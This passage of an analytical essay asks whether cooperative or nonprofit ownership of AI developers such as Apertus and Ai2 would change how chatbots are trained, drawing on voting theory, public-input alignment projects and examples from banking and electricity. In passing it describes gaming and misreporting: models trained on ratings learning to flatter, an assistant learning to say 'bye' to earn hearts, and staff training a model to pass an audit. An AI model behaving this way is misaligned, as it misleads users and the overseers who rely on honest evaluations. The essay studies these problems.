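The second version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. It accepts images and audio and has an optional reasoning mode. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* says the developers still honour opt-outs. They ask users to download updated versions every six months, partly to act on requests to delete personal data. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it aims to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier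 models.

### Which choices needed an absence of investors?

Some of these choices look unlikely for an investor-owned developer, but companies have made others too.

| Choice | Who made it | Would an investor-owned developer do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply new opt-outs to old data | Apertus | Unlikely, unless the law or a lawsuit required it |
| Collect thousands of examples in Romansh | Apertus | Unlikely without a customer who paid for it |
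| Build a model for studying training methods | Ai2 | Rarely |
| Publish the training data and code | Both | Rarely, but Hugging Face has done it |
| Publish the trained parameters | Both | Often, as Meta and Alibaba have |
| Use a ready-made reward model | Apertus | Yes |
| Choose training data by benchmark scores | Both | Yes |

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, is investor-owned, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues class its SmolLM3 model as fully open. The company benefits when more people build and share models, so publishing one helps its business. Foster (2025) argues in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that large AI companies have similar strategic reasons for opening their models. According to Linåker and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta released Llama because wider use would help improve it.

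Apertus's data rules are the best evidence of a different objective, because the team kept the licence filter after measuring its drawbacks. Even here, ownership isn't the only explanation, since the team designed the rules partly to comply with the EU's AI Act, which also applies to companies that offer models in Europe.

### Who owns it, and who pays?

Organisations without investors still need money, and Mozilla has relied on Google for most of its revenue. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, whose mission is to keep the internet open and protect people's privacy, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in Google's antitrust case in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google, which is roughly three-quarters of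 the total.

The American government wanted to ban such payments to weaken Google's hold on search. Muhlheim argued against the ban, reasonably, since losing the money could have killed one of the few browsers that doesn't depend on a large company's technology. But this meant that an organisation that campaigns for competition online was defending payments from a company the court had found to be a monopolist. The payments haven't shaped every decision, though. Firefox blocks many advertising trackers by default, which an advertising company would be unlikely to want.

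Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, has a source of income that fits its mission better. It carries no outside advertising and gets much of its money from paying members. Its chatbot, AskCR, answers members' shopping questions from the organisation's own ratings and articles. If a member wants to know which dishwasher breaks down least, Consumer Reports has no obvious reason to prolong the conversation. It does earn commissions on purchases made through some of its links, so it gains slightly more if members buy a new dishwasher than if they repair the old one. Like CUltivate, Consumer Reports mainly contributes the material its chatbot draws on, so AskCR is better evidence about choosing trustworthy sources than about training a model.

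Ai2 comes closest to a test of the two explanations, because it stayed a nonprofit while its funding changed. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen provided for. People familiar with the matter told the technology news site GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for specific proposals. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

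Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire later reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff, including the core of the Olmo team, had since joined Microsoft.

Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid that same month. According to Ai2 (2026), this small model matches Olmo 3's accuracy on a general knowledge test after training on 49% less text. From August to November, the announcements on Ai2's website mostly covered other work, such as climate models, satellite images, robots and cancer research. Ai2 hasn't given up on language models, since it also released software for training larger ones.

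We would expect this change if an organisation's funders shape its objectives, but it isn't proof that they do. Ai2 lost much of the Olmo team at the same time, and some of them may have left simply because Microsoft has far more computing power. Ai2 also has $152 million over five years to build open models for science. Jon Peddie Research reports that $75 million of this comes from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia, partly as equipment. Nvidia is an investor-owned company that sells chips used to train and run such models.

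BLOOM, an earlier open model, had the opposite split between ownership and funding, with Hugging Face, an investor-owned company, leading the work and the public paying for the computing. Linåker and colleagues report that Hugging Face coordinated the project, which had more than 1,000 contributors, and that the French government subsidised the use of a public supercomputer. The result was an open model in dozens of languages, similar to what the Swiss universities later set out to build.

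On this evidence, who pays for an organisation seems to explain its objectives better than who owns it. Apertus suits Swiss public bodies, Olmo suits scientists, and Firefox sends its searches to Google. But ownership affects who is willing to pay. As in Hansmann's argument about Oxfam, a foundation or a volunteer may give more readily to an organisation that can't pay the money out to shareholders. A government could pay a company to train a model in Romansh, but it would have to write everything it wanted into the contract, and the company would decide anything the contract left out.

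### The people who replace investors

Neither Ai2 nor the Apertus team answers to users. Both have to satisfy funders and other researchers, who have preferences of their own.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the goal of one major project, Tülu 3, was to post-train Meta's pretrained Llama 3 better than Meta had. He writes that work nobody knows about often has almost no value, and that researchers build a reputation largely through relationships. He adds that people at a leading university told him they were building on Olmo, which he counts as a great success. Researchers benefit from having models to build on, and their work may eventually help everyone, but a team that wants to beat Meta will measure itself on much the same tests as Meta.

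Ai2 has also begun to look for other customers. GeekWire reported that Ai2 presented Olmo 3 at its release as suitable for commercial use, after describing earlier versions mainly as scientific tools.

Funders want evidence that their money has done some good, and downloads are easy to count. When Farhadi left Ai2, he cited more than 33 million of them. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus passed four million within a year, but cautions that downloads don't necessarily mean people are using the model. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 organisations or projects outside the team that have used it. A download count measures engagement rather poorly, since it doesn't show whether anyone came back to the model.

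Public funding brings some pressure to be useful. Lavrovsky acknowledges a debate about how much of Switzerland's public computing capacity Apertus should get. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested the model in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 better than the first but still behind commercial models at keeping to its sources, and it hasn't used Apertus in work for clients. The developers risk more by disappointing Liip, which can choose another model, than by disappointing researchers who need to inspect the training data and have few alternatives.

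Some users could give the Apertus team a better measure than downloads or benchmarks. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate official documents, and its migration office handles personal papers in several languages. If staff there recorded every correction they made, the developers could choose between two versions of Apertus by how much work each saved. READ-COOP can do the same with the transcripts its users correct.

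## How would members' wishes become a training objective?

Nearly all the Swiss residents who took a side on the Apertus charter agreed with its principles, but the researchers applied it to only about one training prompt in six. A cooperative's members could lose influence in the same way. For their votes to shape a model, somebody has to choose the question, turn the answers into rules or ratings that training software can use, and check how the trained model behaves. The people who do this work can depart from the members' wishes even when they are trying to follow them.

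### Five members and one setting

Suppose a cooperative with five members has to decide how blunt its chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 (very gentle) to 15 (brutal). The members' ideal settings are 0, 1, 2, 9 and 13. If each member votes for whichever option is closer to their ideal, the median setting, 2, beats every alternative. It beats 5, for example, by three votes to two.

The mean of the five ideals is 5. To compare the two settings, suppose that a member's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal:

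total loss at setting s = Σ (s − member's ideal)²

The total is 4 + 1 + 0 + 49 + 121 = 175 at 2 and 25 + 16 + 9 + 16 + 64 = 130 at 5, so the vote picks the setting that leaves members worse off in total. This result depends on squaring the distances. If dissatisfaction grew in proportion to distance, the totals would be 21 at 2 and 24 at 5, and the vote would have picked the better setting. Squaring makes sense if a slightly wrong tone hardly bothers anyone but a very wrong one makes the chatbot useless.

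The problem arises because the two members who disagree with the majority disagree by a lot. If the ideals were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median and the mean would both be 2 and the problem would disappear. In *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), which applies their theory to markets such as stock exchanges, Hart and Moore found that a cooperative becomes less efficient relative to an outside owner as its members' interests become more skewed and as competition increases. Competition pushes an outside owner towards what customers want, while a cooperative's majority can keep voting for 2.

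An investor might not choose 5 either. If the two members who like bluntness were the customers most likely to leave, an investor might set the chatbot at 9 or higher.

Members could also strike a deal. Moving from 2 to 5 would cut the two blunt members' combined losses by 90 and raise the other members' total by 45, so the two could offer to pay higher dues in exchange. Such a deal is practical among five people but not among a million. A chatbot can let each member choose a tone, which removes much of the conflict, but the cooperative still has to pick a default. Some decisions, such as whether to reward return visits during training, also affect everyone who uses the model.

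### One reward model for people who disagree

A cooperative could skip the vote, ask members to compare pairs of replies, and fit one reward model to all their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to an election too. If a developer pools comparisons from different people without telling the reward model who made each one, the model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, a reply earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another reply. In terms of comparisons,

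Borda score of a reply = average chance that a random member prefers it to another reply

The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, so a real reward model only approximates this.

The Borda count can disagree with a majority vote. Suppose the five members compare four replies, with bluntness levels of 2, 5, 14 and 15.

| Member's ideal | Points for reply 2 | Reply 5 | Reply 14 | Reply 15 |
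|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |

Reply 5 gets the highest score, although it would lose to reply 2 in a direct vote. If staff had offered only replies 2, 5 and 9, reply 2 would have come first, even with the same member preferences. Whoever picks the replies therefore has some power over what the model learns.

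Members can also influence the result by lying. The member whose ideal is 2 could pretend to like reply 15 second best, reply 14 third and reply 5 least. The totals would then be 9, 8, 8 and 5, and reply 2 would win. But if the members at 0 and 1 told the same lie, reply 15, which all three actually like least, would tie with reply 2 for first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count. Members who use the chatbot every day have more reason to exploit it than paid raters, who have little reason to because they may never use the model.

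A deeper problem is that comparisons record which reply people prefer, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes 80 of 100 users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 better off by 30 units each. The total benefit rises by 520 units, but the reply that mentions the grants loses 80% of the comparisons. It would also lose if members voted on it with one vote each.

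Pooling people's comparisons of replies recovers the average benefit in some cases, such as when their disagreements amount to the same kind of random noise for every reply. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover it from comparisons alone. A cooperative could also ask members to rate how much each reply matters to them, though members could exaggerate.

As a partial remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers, an ordinary reward model scored the dangerous answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model, which scored each reply by the bottom of its range, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at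 recognising helpful replies. A cooperative could use the same method to find the replies that split its members most, but somebody would still have to decide whose view should prevail.

### Three companies that asked the public

Investor-owned developers have already tried to use public opinion to train models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people, chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, 275 statements remained.

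The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one almost twice the size of the other, and the researchers scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants support it, but it would fail because its score of 0.475 is below the effective cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which seems slightly unfair given this safeguard. But the safeguard protects only groups that the software detects, so low-income students who voted like everyone else on most subjects would get no protection on Pell Grants.

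The researchers made many other decisions. They kept enough statements to cover 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between two replies. They dropped the suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, since this kind of training couldn't give it a way to do so. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules.

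Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the company's, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and the needs of disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the company's in all nine categories tested and performed about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the company's model declined to answer. This is good evidence that public input can change a model without changing who owns it.

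It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, and people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking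 model on human preference data.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The company reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final wording with the participants.

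Some of OpenAI's reasons for caution were sensible. For example, someone comparing two answers about an election has no reason to consider what would happen if a political campaign requested millions of such answers. A cooperative's managers would have to raise the same objection with members who could replace them.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta study of the replies that people have to choose from, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compared people's preferences with the answers of 21 models and found the models' English replies matched only 41% of those preferences. The models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, while many people preferred more traditional replies or ones that emphasised security.

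A member who tells the chatbot she is struggling with a loss might want a reply that draws on her faith, but she can't show this by choosing among four secular replies. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four replies at once and told it to represent diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. In simulated tests, models trained on these more varied replies also learned preferences that they had barely learned from the usual replies.

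The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters. They published it for anyone to use, including a cooperative that couldn't afford to collect so much data itself.

| Project | Who took part | What they were asked | Who turned the answers into rules or data | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | To propose rules and vote on them | Researchers, using a consensus score | Researchers, with general tests |
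| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | To rank replies and explain why | Researchers and a model, then internal reviewers | OpenAI, without going back to participants |
| Meta, 2025 | 3,603 paid raters in five countries | To choose the best of four replies | Researchers, who published the choices as data | Anyone who trains on the data |

None of these projects needed member ownership. In one respect, they may have done better than a cooperative would, because Anthropic could recruit a cross-section of American adults, while a cooperative hears from people who chose to join.

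But none of the companies invited the public to decide how much weight return visits or thumbs-up ratings should get, or whether the chatbot should carry advertising. A company can consult people about tone and political balance without risking much revenue. Ownership would matter more when members wanted something that would earn the company less money, because they could put the question on the agenda themselves and make the answer binding.

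### Who turns up

That power matters only if members use it. Terras and colleagues report attendance at the annual meetings of READ-COOP, the cooperative behind Transkribus, including members who sent a proxy.

| Year | Share of members attending | Share of votes present | Number attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 61.8% | 81.9% | 34 of 55 |
| 2021 | 56.3% | 69.1% | 49 of 87 |
| 2022 | 36.3% | 53.6% | 41 of 113 |
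| 2023 | 39.5% | 51.1% | 58 of 147 |
| 2024 | 29.2% | 36.4% | 61 of 209 |
| 2025 | 29.4% | 40.6% | 75 of 255 |

Attendance more than doubled in absolute terms, so members haven't lost interest altogether. The founders were probably keener than the people who joined later, which would lower the percentage attending as the cooperative grew. READ-COOP still has much higher participation than most cooperatives. Terras and colleagues cite research that found at least 95% of cooperative members typically take no part in governance.

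Even so, just over 20% of all votes would have been enough for a majority at the 2025 meeting. Members who attended held, on average, about 1.6 times as many votes as those who stayed away, presumably because institutions with several votes were more likely to take part. If the two members of the five-member cooperative who wanted bluntness levels of 1 and 2 stayed away, only three would vote, and the median would rise from 2 to 9.

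READ-COOP's members vote on its statutes, policies and finances, but they influence the software mostly in other ways. Staff interview members, use the interviews to design wider surveys, and show members mock-ups of new features before programming begins. Members can also question staff every day in a private online channel. These methods probably tell the developers more than an annual vote could, but any good software company also studies its customers. Staff also still decide which requests matter.

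In *Can AI Counter Degeneration in Large Cooperatives?*, Meyer describes the same problem in five cooperatives in Austria and northern Italy, each with more than 100 members. Most members depend on the cooperative for their main income, yet few attend events, and boards make most decisions. One manager said the two most influential members usually get what they want, but are also the two most active.

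Meyer planned to hold online discussions from April 2026, with AI transcribing what members said and summarising it for the boards. He is due to hold follow-up interviews in January 2027. Some members predicted that the usual people would turn up. The AI summaries could also introduce bias, since Zhang and colleagues found that models lean towards particular values by default.

A cooperative could instead pick members at random and pay them to study a question, as courts select juries. Suppose 60% of a million members would prefer a training rule if they knew the facts. A random panel of 101 well-informed members would side with that majority about 98% of the time. If the split were 52 to 48, the panel would do so only about two-thirds of the time, but the choice would also matter less.

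At $28 an hour, the lowest rate Meta paid its raters, two eight-hour days for 101 people would cost about $45,000, or less than five cents per member. Each panellist would have one vote in 101 instead of one in a million, and so a much stronger reason to read a report about reward weights. The calculation assumes that everyone invited accepts. If only one in ten did, the panel would again consist largely of people who are inclined to attend meetings, although the organisers could balance it by age, income and how much people use the chatbot.

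### When members choose what pleases them

A representative panel could still train a model to flatter people. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants judging replies about their own quarrels preferred the ones that took their side. But when Anthropic asked Americans for general rules, they chose one that called for replies to be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". The question members answer may therefore matter more than how the cooperative counts their votes. The studies had different participants, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is easy to imagine one person supporting that rule and still preferring replies that take their side.

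A cooperative could ask members to vote on rules, then have trained graders or another model judge replies against them. A member might vote for honest advice but later resent getting it. If she gave those replies a thumbs-down and the cooperative trained its reward model on such ratings, they would gradually push the model away from the rule she voted for.

Delayed ratings would give members time to reconsider the advice they received. The cooperative could randomly assign members to one of two versions of its chatbot and ask them several months later whether they were glad of the advice. Suppose 50% were glad with the old version and 55% with the new one. By the usual statistical standards, the cooperative would need about 1,600 answers per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If one member in five replied, it would have to follow up about 8,000 conversations per version.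 A cooperative with a million members could manage that, but a small one would struggle.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Someone who lost touch with her sister after bad advice might have cancelled her membership. Some who do answer will have persuaded themselves that whatever they did was right. Waiting six months slows development, although the cooperative could train a reward model to predict the later ratings from the original conversations. It would then have to check that the chatbot wasn't learning to get high predicted ratings without giving better advice, much as Meta's assistant learned to say "bye" when Han and colleagues trained it to earn hearts.

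Measuring outcomes avoids relying on people's opinions, and works well where members agree on what counts as success. READ-COOP can count the wrong characters in a transcription, and a coding cooperative could check whether programs run. Success is much harder to measure for family advice. If the cooperative rewarded its chatbot whenever relatives made up, the chatbot might learn to tell everyone to apologise, including people who had good reasons to keep their distance. Members or a panel would still need to vote on which outcomes to combine and how to weigh them.

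Another weakness is that the people who train the model usually also report on how well it follows the rules. Independent audits address this. READ-COOP already has an independent cooperative audit every year, alongside its financial statements, and a chatbot cooperative could hire a second auditor to test its model. For a rule against flattery, the auditor could repeat Cheng and Yu's test of whether a model tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right. The questions would have to stay secret until after the test, or staff could train the model to pass. Members or a panel should choose the auditor, because managers who wanted more usage would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

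Such an audit could show that the model obeys the members' rule but not that the rule is good for them. If they had voted for a chatbot that is always supportive, a flattering model might pass.

An investor-owned company could adopt all of these remedies, and Anthropic already grades relationship advice against written rules. A cooperative's advantage is that its members can order a test that managers would rather not run and insist on seeing the results. At a meeting like READ-COOP's in 2025, they would need about a fifth of all votes to do so.

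## Would member ownership protect people who are not members?

Members could vote on how a cooperative trains its chatbot, but other people affected by the chatbot could not. Suppose a member asks it for advice about a quarrel with her sister over a birthday dinner she skipped. If the chatbot makes the quarrel worse, the sister suffers too, but she probably isn't a member and so has no vote. Other outsiders, such as the targets of scam emails, have more to lose. Members would find a chatbot that rarely refuses requests more convenient, but it would also be more willing to help scammers write those emails.

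Suppose a cooperative could train its chatbot to refuse requests that look like fraud. The stricter version would also turn down some honest requests, which would cost each member $6 a year in inconvenience. It would prevent $30 of fraud a year for every member the cooperative has, because some fraudsters are members too. If the victims are spread evenly across the population, a member who cares only about members' welfare should vote for the change if

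m × $30 > $6

where m is members' share of the population. They would need to make up more than 20% of it. With a million members in a country of 300 million, each would give up $6 to save 10 cents.

Members may also care about strangers. If they put the weight λ from Hart and Zingales's model on other people's losses, they would vote for the change once λ was above about 0.2. But shareholders could care about strangers too. An investor-owned developer would also make a similar calculation, since annoyed users might pay $6 a year less and shareholders are also a small part of the population. If a cooperative is safer for outsiders, that is more likely because its owners and managers gain less from taking risks.

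### Who gains from a gamble

Suppose a developer could release a model before finishing its safety tests. Doing so has a 90% chance of earning an extra $1 billion and a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The developer is worth only $3 billion, so it can't pay more than that in compensation.

shareholders' expected gain = 0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $3 billion = $0.6 billion

everyone's expected gain = 0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $20 billion = −$1.1 billion

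Shareholders would want the release even though it is a bad bet for society as a whole. A cooperative has no share price to raise, and it can't pay its managers in shares. Its managers have good reason to wait if success brings them a small bonus and disaster ends their careers. But members may want the new model quickly, and they can leave for a rival that has already released one.

American thrifts, which are savings institutions that lend mainly for homes, have faced a similar choice. Depositors own some thrifts, and shareholders own others. The government insures deposits at both kinds, so outsiders pay for much of the losses when a thrift's risky bets fail.

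Esty's *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (1997) found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned thrifts than at mutual ones between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to shareholder ownership also put more money into risky assets. A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), compared two thrifts that were very similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting to shareholder ownership. It eventually failed, after paying out large sums to its controlling shareholders.

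The same pattern appeared in the next housing crisis. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, followed about 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3% of the mutual thrifts failed, compared with 11.5% of the shareholder-owned ones. Some of this difference came from the thrifts' finances and local economies. For a thrift with average characteristics, the predicted failure rate is about 2.5% under mutual ownership and 4.4% under shareholder ownership. This gap probably understates the effect of ownership, because the calculation holds constant each thrift's lending to property developers, and shareholder-owned thrifts had chosen to expand this risky lending faster.

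Thrifts choose whether to convert, and managers who already wanted to take risks may have been more eager to convert. Some research has found no significant change after conversion. The evidence is still fairly strong, because both kinds of thrift followed the same regulations and the pattern held in two separate crises.

Mutual thrifts seem to have been cautious because they had no shareholders. Balla and colleagues explain that depositors typically don't vote, or hand their votes to the managers. Managers therefore keep their jobs unless the thrift is close to failing, and nobody pushes them to chase profit. At some mutual savings banks, depositors have no vote at all. A nonprofit also has no shareholders, so it could be cautious for the same reason. An AI cooperative might lose that caution if active members replaced slow managers.

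### Members who shopped around

Corporate credit unions had more demanding owners. Ordinary credit unions own these cooperatives, which hold their owners' spare cash, lend to them and process their payments. According to *National Credit Union Administration* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, five of the 28 corporate credit unions failed between 2008 and mid-2011. Those five had held 75% of the group's assets.

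At the end of 2007, the five corporates had 31 to 74% of their assets in private-label mortgage securities, which are bundles of home loans, many of them risky, that private firms packaged for sale. Ten of the other 23 corporates also held these securities, but they made up only 1 to 19% of their assets. The five wanted to attract and keep members by offering higher returns on deposits and lower prices for services, and risky securities paid more. U.S. Central, which served the other corporates, grew by 22% between 2006 and 2007. Some of the others had deposited 30 to 40% of their own assets with it, so they lost money when it did.

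NCUA, the credit union regulator, put the total cost at $8.7 billion, or $4.9 billion after legal recoveries from firms that had sold the securities. Along the way, it collected $4.8 billion from all federally insured credit unions, including those that had not belonged to any of the five, so outsiders helped pay for risky investments meant to benefit members.

The failures show that a firm can gamble without having shareholders. They don't show that cooperatives are worse, since investor-owned banks bought many of the same securities. Competition for members seems to explain why these cooperatives behaved differently from the mutual thrifts. Households tend to leave their savings where they are, while a credit union's finance manager compares returns and can move the money to a broker. The economic theory of ownership favours cooperatives of businesses partly because such members are attentive.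 Here they seem to have focused more on returns than on risk, even though their own money was at stake.

An AI developer that had to compete for users every month would be more like the corporates than the thrifts.

### Cheap power and other people's air

Rural electric cooperatives supply about 42 million Americans, who own them. Their members want cheap, reliable electricity. Burning coal is one way to provide it, but the carbon dioxide affects everyone, including people who are not members. Coal produced 15% of American electricity in 2024 but almost half of the power sector's carbon dioxide, according to EconoFact.

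NRECA, the electric cooperatives' trade association, reports in *Only Minor Shifts Were Seen in the 2024 Electric Cooperative Fuel Mix* (2026) that coal provided 23.3% of cooperatives' power supply in 2024, compared with 15.1% of all American generation. The difference is larger for the power plants that cooperatives own. Company figures in Hellgren's *Benchmarking Air Emissions of the 100 Largest Electric Power Producers* (2025) show that the nine cooperatives among the 100 together got about 38.5% of their output from coal, compared with 15.4% for all 100. That comparison is a little unfair, because cooperatives often buy renewable power under contract instead of owning wind and solar farms.

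Companies with the same kind of owner also differ enormously.

| Company | Owners | Coal as a share of its own generation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buckeye Power | Cooperatives | 96.1% |
| Basin Electric | Cooperatives | 75.1% |
| Cooperative Energy | Cooperatives | 0% |
| FirstEnergy | Investors | 99.6% |
| PPL | Investors | 79.6% |
| NextEra Energy | Investors | 0.5% |

Past federal policy explains some of the cooperatives' use of coal. Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer describe how the federal government discouraged new gas plants and encouraged coal in the 1970s and 1980s, while cooperatives could borrow cheaply from a federal agency to build plants. Any owner who had inherited those plants might be slow to close them.

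It's also unclear whether coal still serves the members. The cooperatives say they base their decisions on affordability and reliability, and a quarter of the households they serve have incomes below $35,000. Smith (2026), in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*, argues that coal costs members more than the alternatives. She cites an estimate that, even before the large federal subsidies of 2022, 72% of American coal plants were more expensive to run than new local wind, solar and storage. She also cites an estimate that cooperatives could cut wholesale costs by up to 20% by closing their coal plants by 2032, but that estimate relied on subsidies that Congress has since weakened.

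Smith blames boards that members can't easily remove. Middle Georgia EMC serves seven counties, but holds its board election at one church, midweek, for an hour and a half. All three directors up for election in 2025 won unopposed. At Citizens Electric in Missouri, a committee appointed by the board votes on behalf of members who have signed a proxy form, until they cancel it.

If Smith is right, members and outsiders both want less coal, and better elections would help both. But at a cooperative where coal is cheaper, better elections would probably keep the plant open. A useful test would compare cooperatives that hold contested elections with similar ones that don't. Until someone does that, the fuel figures are only suggestive evidence of a conflict between members and outsiders.

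NRECA reports that cooperatives cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 87% between 2005 and 2024 and their nitrogen oxides by 74%, but their carbon dioxide by only 22%. Members who live near a plant breathe the first two, so self-interest may have helped. But the power industry as a whole also cut those two far more than carbon dioxide, and federal law limits them much more strictly. The law was probably the main reason for the larger cuts, whoever owned the plants.

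Melvin (2025) reports in *US power sector pushes back against climate regulations* that cooperatives and large investor-owned utilities also both supported the Trump administration's plan to roll back emissions standards for power plants. They argued that their emissions were negligible on a global scale, an argument almost any single emitter could make.

### Which harms would user-owners care about?

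AI can cause this kind of harm quite directly, because data centres use a lot of electricity. EconoFact names their growth as one reason coal's decline is slowing. A Pew Research Center analysis cited by NRECA found that about two-thirds of planned American data centres are in rural areas. If an AI cooperative bought coal power, its members in cities would get cheaper computing, while other people would live beside the power plant.

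Many other harms fall mainly on users, so the owners of a users' cooperative would have a direct reason to prevent them.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Would self-interested user-owners try to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of private conversations | Users | Yes |
| Wrong answers about medicine or law | Users | Yes, if they can recognise the errors |
| Flattery during a quarrel | Users and the people they quarrel with | Only partly, since many users like it |
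| Compulsive use | A minority of users | Only if the majority sympathises |
| Scams and impersonation | Mostly strangers | Only if members are a large share of the population |
| Lost jobs | Workers in certain occupations | Probably not, if most members gain from cheaper services |
| Pollution from power plants | Neighbours and the wider world | Probably not |
| Help with weapons, or an AI system that people can't control | Everyone | Possibly, because members would suffer too |

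The last row differs from scams because the possible harm is much larger. Suppose that, for each member, a precaution costs $6 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm, with the total harm spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. Self-interested members would vote for it if they made up more than 0.6% of the world's population, or 48 million people. A very large cooperative might therefore take more care to prevent a catastrophe than ordinary fraud. But members would have to believe the estimate, and many people notice a refused request more easily than a small chance of disaster.

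Members' interests can conflict over jobs, both with those of outsiders and with one another's. If a chatbot replaced translators, a translator who belonged to the cooperative would have one vote against those of the many members who now paid less for translations. Overdraft fees create the same kind of conflict among credit union members.

### If nearly everyone joined

Defenders of member ownership could reply that a large enough cooperative would come close to being the public. The arithmetic partly supports this. If 60 million people in a country of 300 million belonged to the cooperative, members would bear 20% of the losses from fraud, just enough for them to break even on the stricter chatbot. If membership grew any further, they would gain from it. Hansmann's view that democratic governments are essentially consumer cooperatives also supports the reply.

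Rural electric cooperatives serve 42 million people, but those people belong to about 830 local distributors, each of which can treat its own emissions as too small to matter. A single national AI cooperative would avoid that problem, but it would leave out foreigners, most children and people who avoid AI. A majority of members could also outvote the translators. With low turnout, the members who vote would resemble the public much less than the full membership does.

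Reserving some power for outsiders would probably work better than trying to enrol every non-user in the cooperative for free. Few people would attend meetings about a product they didn't use, and those who did might belong to a campaign or work for a competitor.

### Seats, limits and laws

A member-owned developer could protect people who are not members by putting representatives of the public on its board. If they held three of nine seats, they would lose 6 to 3 whenever the members' directors voted together, though they would need only two allies to win. Their presence would at least make it harder to hide a bad test result. They would have more power if the charter gave them a veto over a few decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed a test of whether it would help people make weapons. Confining the veto to such decisions would limit the disputes that Hansmann expects when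 owners with different interests share a board.

Who appoints the public directors would matter as much as how many there are. Smith reports that some electric cooperatives require every candidate to win approval from a nominating committee chosen by the existing board. An AI cooperative that picked its own public directors could fill the seats with people who never objected. A regulator could appoint the public directors instead, or the cooperative could draw them by lot from nonmembers.

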